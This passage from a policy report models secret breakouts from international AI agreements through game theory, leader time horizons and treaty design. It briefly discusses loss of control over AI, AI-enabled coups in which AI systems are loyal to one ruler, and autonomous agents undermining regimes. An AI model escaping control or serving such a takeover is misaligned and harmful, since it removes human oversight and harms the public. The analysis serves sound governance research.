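A government's denial is therefore weak evidence, because a government would probably deny involvement either way. Records of who paid for the work and who signed for it are more useful, especially if the people who wrote them never expected foreigners to read them. The leader's actions after he learned of the work are also evidence. A leader whose officials deceived him has reason to dismiss them and open the files, while one who approved the work has reason to protect them. Yeltsin dismissed no one, which counts against him, though he may have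 been too weak to dismiss them.

The Soviet government approved the programme, and Alibek writes in *Biohazard* that nearly every important government institution took part. By these tests, the programme did not begin as the work of rogue officials. The internal papers show that officials later delayed orders and misled Gorbachev, but he also lied on their behalf.

The CIA case looks most like officials acting alone, since neither Nixon nor Ford had anything to gain from keeping 11 grams of toxin in a storeroom. There is no evidence of an instruction to keep it, though a spoken one would have left no trace.

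It is still unclear whether South Korea's government knew about the uranium enrichment. Fourteen scientists using equipment they already had could have enriched 200 milligrams without anyone in the government noticing. The refusals of 2002 and 2003 are the main reason to doubt the government's claim that it didn't know, and the best evidence would be the letters between the ministry and the institute before each refusal. The claim is probably true if the ministry asked whether the lasers had ever been used on uranium and the institute said no, but it was an excuse if the ministry already knew that they had.

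A leader can also approve a programme in general terms, avoid asking about the details and later truthfully deny knowing them. Brezhnev may have done this. Evidence that officials kept a leader uninformed would not clear him if he had made clear that he preferred not to know.

### Who would be in this position in AI

Under a treaty limiting advanced AI, a military programme would most resemble the Soviet one, with a secret budget, staff who expect to outlast any president, and clearances that keep critics out. A state laboratory would be closer to the South Korean institute. Its director could approve a forbidden training run on lawfully declared computers, describe it as permitted research, and carry it out with a small team. Private developers have no close equivalent in the three cases, because they can pay for a run themselves and need no official approval. Their time horizons may also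 be shorter than a government's. A company that expects to run out of money next year has much the same reason to gamble on a quick gain as a leader who expects to lose office. The company's government could be in breach of the treaty before any minister had heard of the run, and would then have to choose between reporting a leading domestic company and keeping quiet about a model that might be useful.

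## Models of a secret advance under an AI agreement

A government that discovers a forbidden AI project can respond effectively only until the project succeeds. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how long such a project might take to succeed and whether an agreement to pause AI development could survive that threat. Gan treats each country as a single decision-maker, so nobody in the model can lose office or hide a project from a minister.

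In the model, two countries are developing AI, and the front-runner is six months ahead of the follower. Under the agreement, both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The front-runner proposes a level of monitoring, and both countries race if the follower refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. A country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme.

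Survival is worth 1 unit to each country, and sole strategic control of advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race, so each gets a total of 3. The chance of catastrophe, including loss of control over AI, is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 units, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

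| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Successful breakout: it advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Contested race: both advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

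### How much detection deters cheating

A government that discovers cheating in time will restart its programme, because a contested race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. A violator therefore gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 otherwise. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating is worth

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) = 3.2 − 2.2p.

This equals 2.5, the value of complying, when p is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. Monitoring costs the same either way, so it does not affect the comparison.

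At that threshold, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A fairly small chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because the violator would gain only 0.7 units by succeeding and lose 1.5 if its rival responded. If a successful breakout were worth 5 units, the chance of detection would have to be 62.5 per cent.

Gan assumes that monitoring is equally likely to uncover a violation in any month. If the rival has 12 months to respond, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection requires about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring. That would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2 units, although cooperation is worth only 1.5 units more than a race.

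### Why the response window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the front-runner, twice its original lag. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from picking up the front-runner's ideas, and it has fewer left to pick up as the gap closes.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 24 months, the follower has 16 times as much computing power, which makes its own research four times as fast in the model. The gap in capability has not changed, but a secret project would now close it in 5.74 months instead of 12.

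The table shows how this affects the agreement. Monitoring costs each country 27 units for each discovery it would produce per month on average, so the 0.032 discoveries per month required at the start cost about 0.86 units.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries a month needed to deter it | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
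| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A country accepts the agreement only if cooperation is still worth at least the 1.0 it would get from racing. Monitoring can therefore reduce the value of cooperation by at most 1.5 units, which allows about 0.056 discoveries a month. That rate deters cheating only if the response window is at least 6.89 months, and the window falls below this after month 18.9. More monitoring could still deter cheating in month 24, but both countries would then prefer to race.

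Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if a government needs two months to restart its programme after a discovery, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5.

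Rivals have less time to respond when they are more evenly matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the front-runner could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would work at the original monitoring cost.

### What the example assumes

The date of 18.9 months depends on payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan chose as illustrations, so it is not a forecast. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. Gan also fixes the time for responding to cheating by the front-runner at 12 months. If that window shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation could end after month 12.4. The monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out the danger that inspections reveal military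 secrets, which Coe and Vaynman describe.

The model also assumes that a violator wins by overtaking its paused rival. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the front-runner. But if the front-runner restarts on schedule, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead before then.

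The results also depend on the assumed risk of catastrophe. In one variant, where a race carries an 80 per cent risk, a government that discovered cheating would at first rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter its rival. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder variant, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, each country gains so little from cooperation that the agreement lasts only a few days at the original monitoring cost.

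The shrinking window is a more robust result than any of these dates. As long as computing power keeps growing and the follower can do some research of its own, it needs less and less time to catch up with a paused front-runner. Negotiators would miss this if they looked only at the gap in capability, which stays the same.

All the payoffs in the game arrive at the end, so a late discovery hurts a violator as much as an early one. Gan notes that with discounting, a late discovery would hurt it less, and deterrence would need more monitoring if the gain from cheating stayed the same. The dates in the example are therefore the latest its inputs allow. In Gan's sensitivity tests, computing growth and the cost of monitoring affect the date most. The tests also vary the discount rate, but for a country rather than for a leader who could lose office.

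### What the first violator gains

The design of an agreement can affect the size of a violator's head start. In *Part III* of a report on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider AI chips with a built-in tamper-resistant processor. Under a verification agreement, the processor would report what the chip had computed, while under a ruleset agreement it would block forbidden computations.

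In their model, cooperation is worth 1 to each country, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the first violator gains by cheating only if

1.5 × 0.9 × (its chance of winning) > 1.

It would therefore need at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning were worth 2, a 56 per cent chance would be enough.

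If a violation were detected quickly under a verification agreement, the violator's chance of winning the race would stay close to half, because its rival could soon join. But both countries would have large numbers of unrestricted chips, so the race could be very fast and dangerous. Aarne and Petrie point out that this danger may discourage cheating.

A ruleset agreement would prevent most violations, but a government that got around the rules would have a larger advantage because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. If every chip also needed regular software updates approved by all the main members, the violator could shut down its rivals' chips by refusing to approve the next update. Aarne and Petrie expect physical tampering to be slow, since someone would have to alter each chip, but a software flaw could remove the restrictions from many chips at once. A ruleset agreement could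 therefore be safer against ordinary cheating but more dangerous if somebody discovers such a flaw.

The 74 per cent threshold is probably too high, because the model treats defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat to catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.5, the violator would need only a 61 per cent chance of winning.

If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cheating is unattractive even to a country certain to win the race. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at two thirds (1/1.5), but their inequality implies one third (1 − 1/1.5).

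### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans have proposed a crash programme like the Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing to build it would defeat its own purpose. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. The rapid progress needed for such an advantage would also make losing control of the system more likely, and whoever did control it could overpower the institutions of their own country.

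Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. They call this a trust dilemma, in which a country races only because it fears that the other will. Their payoff table fits this argument if each country gets 10 when both hold back and 1 when both race, while a country racing alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival is complying, a country should comply when

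10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above one in nine. This is why they think imperfect verification would be enough.

Their optimism depends on a lone violator doing worse than it would under mutual restraint. In Gan's example it does better (3.2 against 2.5), but it would do worse if the risk of catastrophe when one country advances were more than 34 per cent instead of 20. Gan's game would then also be a trust dilemma, and a country confident that its rival was complying would have no reason to cheat. Much of the difference between the two models' conclusions therefore depends on how dangerous a government thinks its own secret project would be.

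Katzke and Futerman make a strong case against racing for superintelligence, but a weaker one against smaller violations. A government might break the agreement to build a system that is militarily useful but far from decisive. Such a system would be less likely to provoke an attack or escape control, so the dangers they describe would be less of a deterrent.

### Would frightened governments still cheat?

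The same question applies to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommendation for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume five years later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared projects.

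Commenters on the plan disagree about whether either government would want a covert project. Some argue that governments frightened enough to accept such strict limits would be too frightened to break them. Others reply that frightened governments would agree on a lower cap, and each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it.

The reply is persuasive for small violations. Suppose one step above the cap raises the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and each country would lose 100 units in a catastrophe. Each country's expected loss from the step is then 2 units. If a country that takes the step alone also gains 3 units at its rival's expense, both will want to forbid it, but each would gain 1 unit overall by taking it secretly. If they feared catastrophe twice as much, the expected loss would be 4 units and neither would take the step. But they would probably also agree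 on a lower cap, and a smaller, safer step above that cap could be tempting again.

Fear should deter a secret attempt to build superintelligence more than a small secret step, because the attempt carries much more risk. A small step may also bring too little benefit to justify the risk of discovery.

Fear of catastrophe may restrain the leading country more than the one behind. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states choosing whether to pause or to race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough. If they consider it less bad, the front-runner may still pause while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. The model does not include secret violations, but by the same reasoning the follower may be more tempted to commit one.

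Fear can even encourage cheating if a government believes that its rival is already cheating. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which an AI catastrophe would harm both countries equally, whichever one caused it. If the risk is the same whoever deploys first, a country that expects its rival to deploy cannot reduce the danger by waiting. The expected harm from a catastrophe lowers the payoffs from going first and going second by the same amount, so only the prize and the cost of development affect the choice. Tan notes that this is true at any discount rate.

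A country that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has another reason to go first. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent for its own project and 20 per cent for its rival's, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units, going first is worth an extra 10 units. This extra value would be larger if the country feared catastrophe more.

Tan's result applies to a race already under way. A country that trusts its rival to keep a pause can avoid the risk by keeping it too. In Gan's game, for example, a lone violator raises the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent. Fear of AI therefore supports an agreement only while each government believes that the other is complying. Verification is needed to maintain that belief, but Finke assumes that governments more worried about AI will care less about how verifiable an agreement is. If so, the governments most willing to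 sign might accept inspections too weak to keep them from suspecting their rivals and cheating in response.

### Countries without leaders

None of these models includes elections, changes of government or a political leader who can lose office. A search of one preprint archive found no other model of an AI treaty that includes any of these, though one may exist elsewhere. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts games by Fearon and Powell to a related problem, in which one state tries to show that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten another's sovereignty. It also treats each state as a single actor, although a rival might reasonably doubt that the next government would show the same restraint.

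Katzke and Futerman come closest to considering leaders when they warn that the few people controlling a superintelligence could more easily carry out a coup. They treat this as a danger to the state, but a leader who expected to be one of those people might see it as a benefit.

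## An elected leader and an autocrat facing the same secret AI project

In Gan's example, a country that secretly advances gains 0.7 units if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time. A country has no term limit, so it counts both figures in full. The leader who approves the project may weigh one more heavily, depending on when he expects each to arrive. Adding this leader to the model takes only one new number. Gan did not include a leader, so every figure below that involves one comes from this report's extension of the model.

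### One new number

Let r be the weight a leader gives to the loss from exposure, divided by the weight he gives to the gain from success. Exposure here means discovery while the rival can still respond. A leader with an r of 1 weighs the loss and the gain equally, as Gan's countries do. A leader with an r of 0.5 gives the loss half as much weight as the gain, perhaps because he expects to leave office before the loss occurs.

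If p is the detection probability, cheating brings him an expected gain of 0.7(1 − p) and an expected loss of 1.5rp. He complies if

p ≥ 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5r).

In Gan's model, each country would pay for monitoring that yields at most 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, the chance of discovery within a 12-month response window is 49 per cent. The last column of the table shows how long the window must be for that much monitoring to deter each leader.

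| r | Detection probability needed | Response window needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 3.8 months |
| 1 | 32% | 6.9 months |
| 0.5 | 48% | 11.9 months |
| 0.25 | 65% | 19.0 months |

Even on the first day, monitoring at this limit deters a leader only if r is at least 0.49. It barely deters a leader whose r is 0.5, and only for the first few weeks, because the follower's window starts at 12 months and then shrinks. It never deters a leader whose r is 0.25. If r is 2, the agreement holds until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, after which the pause would end before a secret project could catch up.

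The agreement has to deter the leaders of both countries. If their response windows are equally long, it needs enough monitoring to deter the leader with the lower r.

### Four leaders and two dates

Suppose four leaders each have a yearly discount factor of 0.97 and give half weight to anything that happens after they leave office. The first is an elected leader one year into a four-year term, with an even chance of re-election. The second is an elected leader who has just over two years left and cannot run again. The third is a secure autocrat with a survival rate of 0.95, and the fourth is an autocrat who fears removal and has a survival rate of 0.75.

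The breakthrough comes in either year 2 or year 8, and the harm from exposure comes in year 4 in every case. The rival must discover the project before the breakthrough, but the harm can come after it because sanctions and a renewed race take time to do damage.

| Leader | r, breakthrough in year 2 | Detection needed | r, breakthrough in year 8 | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected, early in first term | 0.71 | 40% | 1.69 | 22% |
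| Elected, cannot run again | 0.47 | 50% | 1.13 | 29% |
| Secure autocrat | 0.90 | 34% | 1.23 | 27% |
| Autocrat who fears removal | 0.79 | 37% | 1.35 | 26% |

A quick breakthrough puts r below 1 for all four leaders, because the gain comes before the loss. A slow one puts it above 1. The leader who cannot run again has the lowest r in both columns. He is certain to be in office for a quick breakthrough and gone by the time of the loss, and this known departure date lowers his r more than a high risk of removal lowers the insecure autocrat's. If the breakthrough takes eight years, he will be gone before both the gain and the loss, so only ordinary discounting makes him weigh them differently.

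The first-term leader might still be in office in year 4, so he gives the loss more weight. Voters could also remove him. If that prospect doubled the weight he gave to exposure, his r for a quick breakthrough would rise from 0.71 to 1.41, and a 25 per cent chance of detection would deter him. The leader who cannot run again does not face this pressure, which fits the finding that democracies get into more disputes when a term limit rules out re-election.

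The secure autocrat's r changes least between the two dates because he expects to remain in power throughout. The r of an autocrat who fears removal is harder to estimate because it depends on whether exposure would make his removal more likely. If he expects to lose power whatever he does, his r could be much lower than the value in the table.

Concern for what happens after leaving office matters more than regime type here. If all four leaders counted only their time in office, the r of the elected leader who cannot run again would be zero for a quick breakthrough, and only certain detection would deter him. Neither elected leader would value a breakthrough in year 8, so neither would have a reason to start that project. The insecure autocrat's r would be 0.53 for the quick breakthrough and 3.57 for the slow one.

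The secure autocrat looks safest in the quick case partly because the gain and the loss in the table are single events. Suppose instead that the gain brings 0.7 units every year from year 2 onwards, while the loss takes away 1.5 units a year for ten years. If both autocrats count only their time in office, the secure one has an r of 0.47 and the insecure one 0.51. The secure autocrat is then slightly more tempted, like the secure leader with a lasting advantage in the earlier model.

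Regime type also affects the chance of exposure. At the invented rates used earlier (40 per cent a year in an open society and 10 per cent in a closed one), a two-year project has a 64 per cent chance of being exposed in the open society and a 19 per cent chance in the closed one. On the table's figures, the elected leader who cannot run again would comply, because a 50 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter him. Both autocrats would cheat, although their r is higher. If the project took only one year, the chance of exposure in the open society would fall to 40 per cent, and the elected leader would cheat too.

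### A breakthrough within one term

An AI project could plausibly finish before or after a leader leaves office. In Gan's model, a project running at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which is less than half of a four-year term. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose published forecasts for this stage are much less certain. Their medians range from 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

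A leader therefore has to decide without knowing which column of the table applies. If the elected leader who cannot run again thinks years 2 and 8 are equally likely, his r is 0.66, and he complies only if the chance of detection is at least 41 per cent.

Progress in Gan's model also speeds up toward the end. Development takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point on the model's capability index, and only three more to finish. A leader who left office in month 15 would hand over a project that looked half finished but that his successor could soon complete. This could encourage a departing leader to start early or to rush the last stage.

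### AI as a means of staying in power

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), one reason to break an AI agreement is that the developer gets most of the benefits while everyone shares the risk of catastrophe. A leader who used forbidden AI to stay in office would concentrate the benefits further.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how this might happen. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey him. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one person. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots put his orders first, and the military might deploy them in a crisis before anyone had decided how they should respond to an illegal order.

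An elected leader could also seize power without robots. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state brings all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to help his party win landslides, choose which opponents to prosecute and carry out a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power. He declares an emergency and eventually dissolves the legislature. Forethought argues that established democracies are vulnerable to this too, and that whoever seized power this way might hold it indefinitely. All of this requires AI far more capable than any available when the report appeared in April 2025.

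If success could extend a leader's rule, survival in office becomes part of the prize. Let V be the value he puts on the extra time in power, on the same scale as the 0.7 units. The detection probability needed becomes

(0.7 + V) / (0.7 + V + 1.5r).

If V is also 0.7, the effect is the same as halving r. For the autocrat who fears removal and expects a breakthrough in year 2, the detection needed rises from 37 to 54 per cent, more than Gan's countries would pay for. V should be small for a secure autocrat, who expects to stay anyway. It could be large for an elected leader who cannot run again, since he otherwise has no chance of staying. His approaching departure would then add to his temptation to violate the agreement only if the breakthrough came before he left.

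There is some evidence that AI already helps a government keep control. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that local police agencies in China bought more facial recognition technology after political unrest. Because troubled places buy more, comparing unrest in places with and without the technology would be misleading. The study therefore used weather that tends to bring people onto the streets. Such weather led to less unrest where the police had already acquired more of the technology. AI bought by other local agencies had no such effect, which makes it less likely that local wealth or better administration explains the result.

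Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Facial recognition helps a ruler control crowds, but a ruler who fears removal often has more to fear from his own officers. A cap on training runs would also leave this kind of surveillance legal. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that AI makes mass surveillance much cheaper and can support authoritarian practices under any formal type of regime. V should therefore include only the control a forbidden system would add to what a leader could get lawfully, and nobody knows how much that would be.

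*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Such states depend on loyalty to the nation or the party, which an AI agent can only simulate, and autonomous agents could break the law or undermine the regime. Automation could also leave many citizens unemployed and resentful. These longer-term risks might not restrain a ruler who mainly wants to survive the next two years.

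His supporters have a more immediate reason to object. Forethought notes that a ruler could eventually replace even the people who helped him seize power. A general or party official who understood this would have reason to block or expose a secret project. Their opposition offers some protection if they can restrain the leader, but very little if he can dismiss them first.

### Where the American and Chinese leaders stand

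Constitutional rules and dates are enough to place the two presidents in this scheme, though they say nothing about what either man wants.

Donald Trump won presidential elections in 2016 and 2024, and the Twenty-second Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so he is an elected leader who cannot run again. His term ends on 20 January 2029. A two-year project started in early December 2026 would finish a few weeks before he left office, and an eight-year project would finish during the second presidential term after his.

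The result is very sensitive to that date. For any leader with this departure date who gives half weight to events after he leaves, r is 0.47 if the breakthrough comes just before his departure. If it comes a month or two later, the gain also falls after his departure and r roughly doubles, to about 0.95. A short delay in building a data centre could push the breakthrough back that far.

Xi Jinping has no fixed departure date. China removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi began a third term in 2023, according to HeadTopics' *시진핑, 2027년 당대회서 4연임 유력…중국 권력 구조 변화*. The legislature will decide in 2028 whether to give him another term, which could keep him in the presidency until 2033. His power rests more on being general secretary of the Communist Party, a position he has held since 2012. The party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027, according to Global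 Times' *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese Communist Party's fifth plenum* calls another term for him likely.

Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) reports that Xi has no designated successor and that purges have reduced the commission that runs the armed forces from seven members to two. This fits both autocrats in the table, since a secure ruler could do it because nobody can stop him and a frightened one because he suspects his generals. In two years, Xi will have passed both the congress and the vote on the presidency. In eight years he will be 81, so his health will matter more than either.

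These positions may change before any treaty needs enforcing. On Plan A's timetable, Trump's successor would almost certainly sign for the United States in 2029. The pause, from 2035 to 2040, would span two American presidential terms, and Xi would be in his eighties throughout. Negotiators would do better to plan for all four kinds of leader than to design the terms around Trump and Xi.

### What treaty designers could change

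Finke expects the main penalty for a violator to be damage to its reputation. That damage comes slowly and falls largely on later governments, so it does little to deter a leader who is about to leave office. The table shows how r changes if the penalty comes sooner, or if it ends when the leader leaves office. The breakthrough comes in year 2 in every case.

| Leader | Loss in year 4, as before | Loss in year 1 | Loss in year 4, but only if he is still in office |
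|---|---|---|---|
| Elected, early in first term | 0.71 | 1.03 | 0.47 |
| Elected, cannot run again | 0.47 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Secure autocrat | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| Autocrat who fears removal | 0.79 | 1.15 | 0.38 |

Early penalties help most with the leader who cannot run again. Bringing the loss forward to year 1 cuts the chance of detection needed to deter him from 50 to 31 per cent. Negotiators could do this by agreeing on the penalties in advance and making them automatic. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had such a clause. United Nations sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the agreement reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month.

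An automatic penalty for AI violations would carry more risk of error. Inspectors might mistake a permitted training run for a forbidden one, and members would then have little time to correct the mistake. Gan's game assumes that every reported violation is real. Automatic sanctions also cannot begin until someone discovers the project, so they remove only the delay after discovery.

Penalties that bind successors raise r for all four leaders in the table because they all care somewhat about what happens after they leave, but would have no effect on a leader who didn't. These penalties also give a new leader less reason to admit to a secret project he inherited, since they deny him the fresh start that leader-specific punishment offers.

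One compromise would be to lift the penalty when the new government dismantles the project. This worked reasonably well for a radar, since satellites could observe its demolition. But a trained AI model is a file, so inspectors would struggle to confirm that nobody had kept a copy.

Faster detection can help in two ways, by raising the chance of exposure and by bringing the penalty forward. If monitoring cost half as much, Gan's countries would pay for a 74 per cent chance of discovery within 12 months. That would deter any leader with an r above about 0.17, including one with an r of 0.25. The benefit falls as the response window shrinks. By month 24 of the pause, monitoring would deter only leaders with an r of at least 1.24 at the original price, or at least 0.52 at half the price. None of the four would comply at the original price if the breakthrough was two years away and the penalty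 came in year 4.

Rewards for complying can deter cheating even when penalties are weak. Suppose members receive chips, research or income worth an extra 0.2 units, and a violator loses them whether it succeeds or fails. The gain from cheating falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and the loss from exposure rises from 1.5 to 1.7. With an r of 0.47, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 50 to 38 per cent.

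When benefits arrive matters as well as how large they are. The leader who cannot run again gives a benefit due in year 1 a weight of 0.97, and one due in year 4 a weight of 0.44. But a benefit he has already received no longer deters him, because he cannot lose it by cheating. Small, regular payments would therefore work better for leaders with different departure dates than one large payment at the start or the end. However, a member that cheats undetected would keep collecting these payments until the breakthrough.

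A quick lawful exit could also make cheating less attractive. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, shorter than most, for leaving an AI agreement. A president with 25 months left could then withdraw openly and still have 21 months for unrestricted development. His rivals would have the same 21 months, so withdrawing would tempt him only if he expected to win an open race.

Treaty designers could also try to reduce V. Forethought recommends domestic rules for democracies under which no single person controls enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and armed forces buy these systems from several independent suppliers. If an AI agreement included these rules, a leader would have less to gain personally from a secret breakthrough, whatever its value to the country. But as Forethought acknowledges, a leader who had already gained enough power might ignore these rules.

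### When the prize is too large for horizons to matter

In Gan's game, a successful violator escapes every penalty, so the length of time a leader expects to stay in office can matter only through the risk that the rival discovers the project in time. Advanced AI would fit this assumption if it gave its owner complete dominance, because he could then ignore sanctions and dictate terms to anyone who tried to impose them.

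If G is the gain from success and L the loss from exposure, a leader cheats when

r < G(1 − p) / (Lp).

If the chance of detection is the 49 per cent that Gan's countries would pay for and the loss is 1.5, a leader with an r of 2 cheats when the gain is more than about 2.8 units, and one with an r of 0.25 complies when it is less than about 0.36. Leaders with an r between 0.25 and 2 all cheat if the gain is above that range and all comply if it is below. Gan's figure of 0.7 is well inside the range, so the objection holds only if the gain is about four times as large.

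Making sole control of advanced AI more valuable raises L as well as G. In Gan's payoffs, a country that cooperates expects a half share of control, and exposure leads to a race in which it is more likely to lose that share in a catastrophe. If sole control is worth 20 units instead of 4, G rises to 6.3 and L to 3.9. The chance of detection needed then ranges from 45 per cent for an r of 2 to 87 per cent for an r of 0.25, so the leader's horizon still makes a large difference. The countries would be willing to pay for much more monitoring, enough for an 82 per cent chance of discovery over 12 months if inspectors could use the extra money.

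The objection does hold if the violator loses nothing when exposed, because L is then zero and only certain detection would deter anyone. It also holds if the rival has almost no time to respond. With a one-month window and the original monitoring, the chance of timely discovery is about 5 per cent, and a leader would comply only with an r above 8. As computing power grows during a pause, the game therefore moves towards a point where almost any leader would cheat.

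A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether a lead in AI could bring that kind of dominance. The paper warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

Even a leader who believes a breakthrough would be decisive won't be tempted by it if he gives it no weight. A president who leaves office in two years and counts only his time in office gains nothing from a breakthrough in year 8, however large. If he thinks it could come in 18 months, its size matters a great deal to him.
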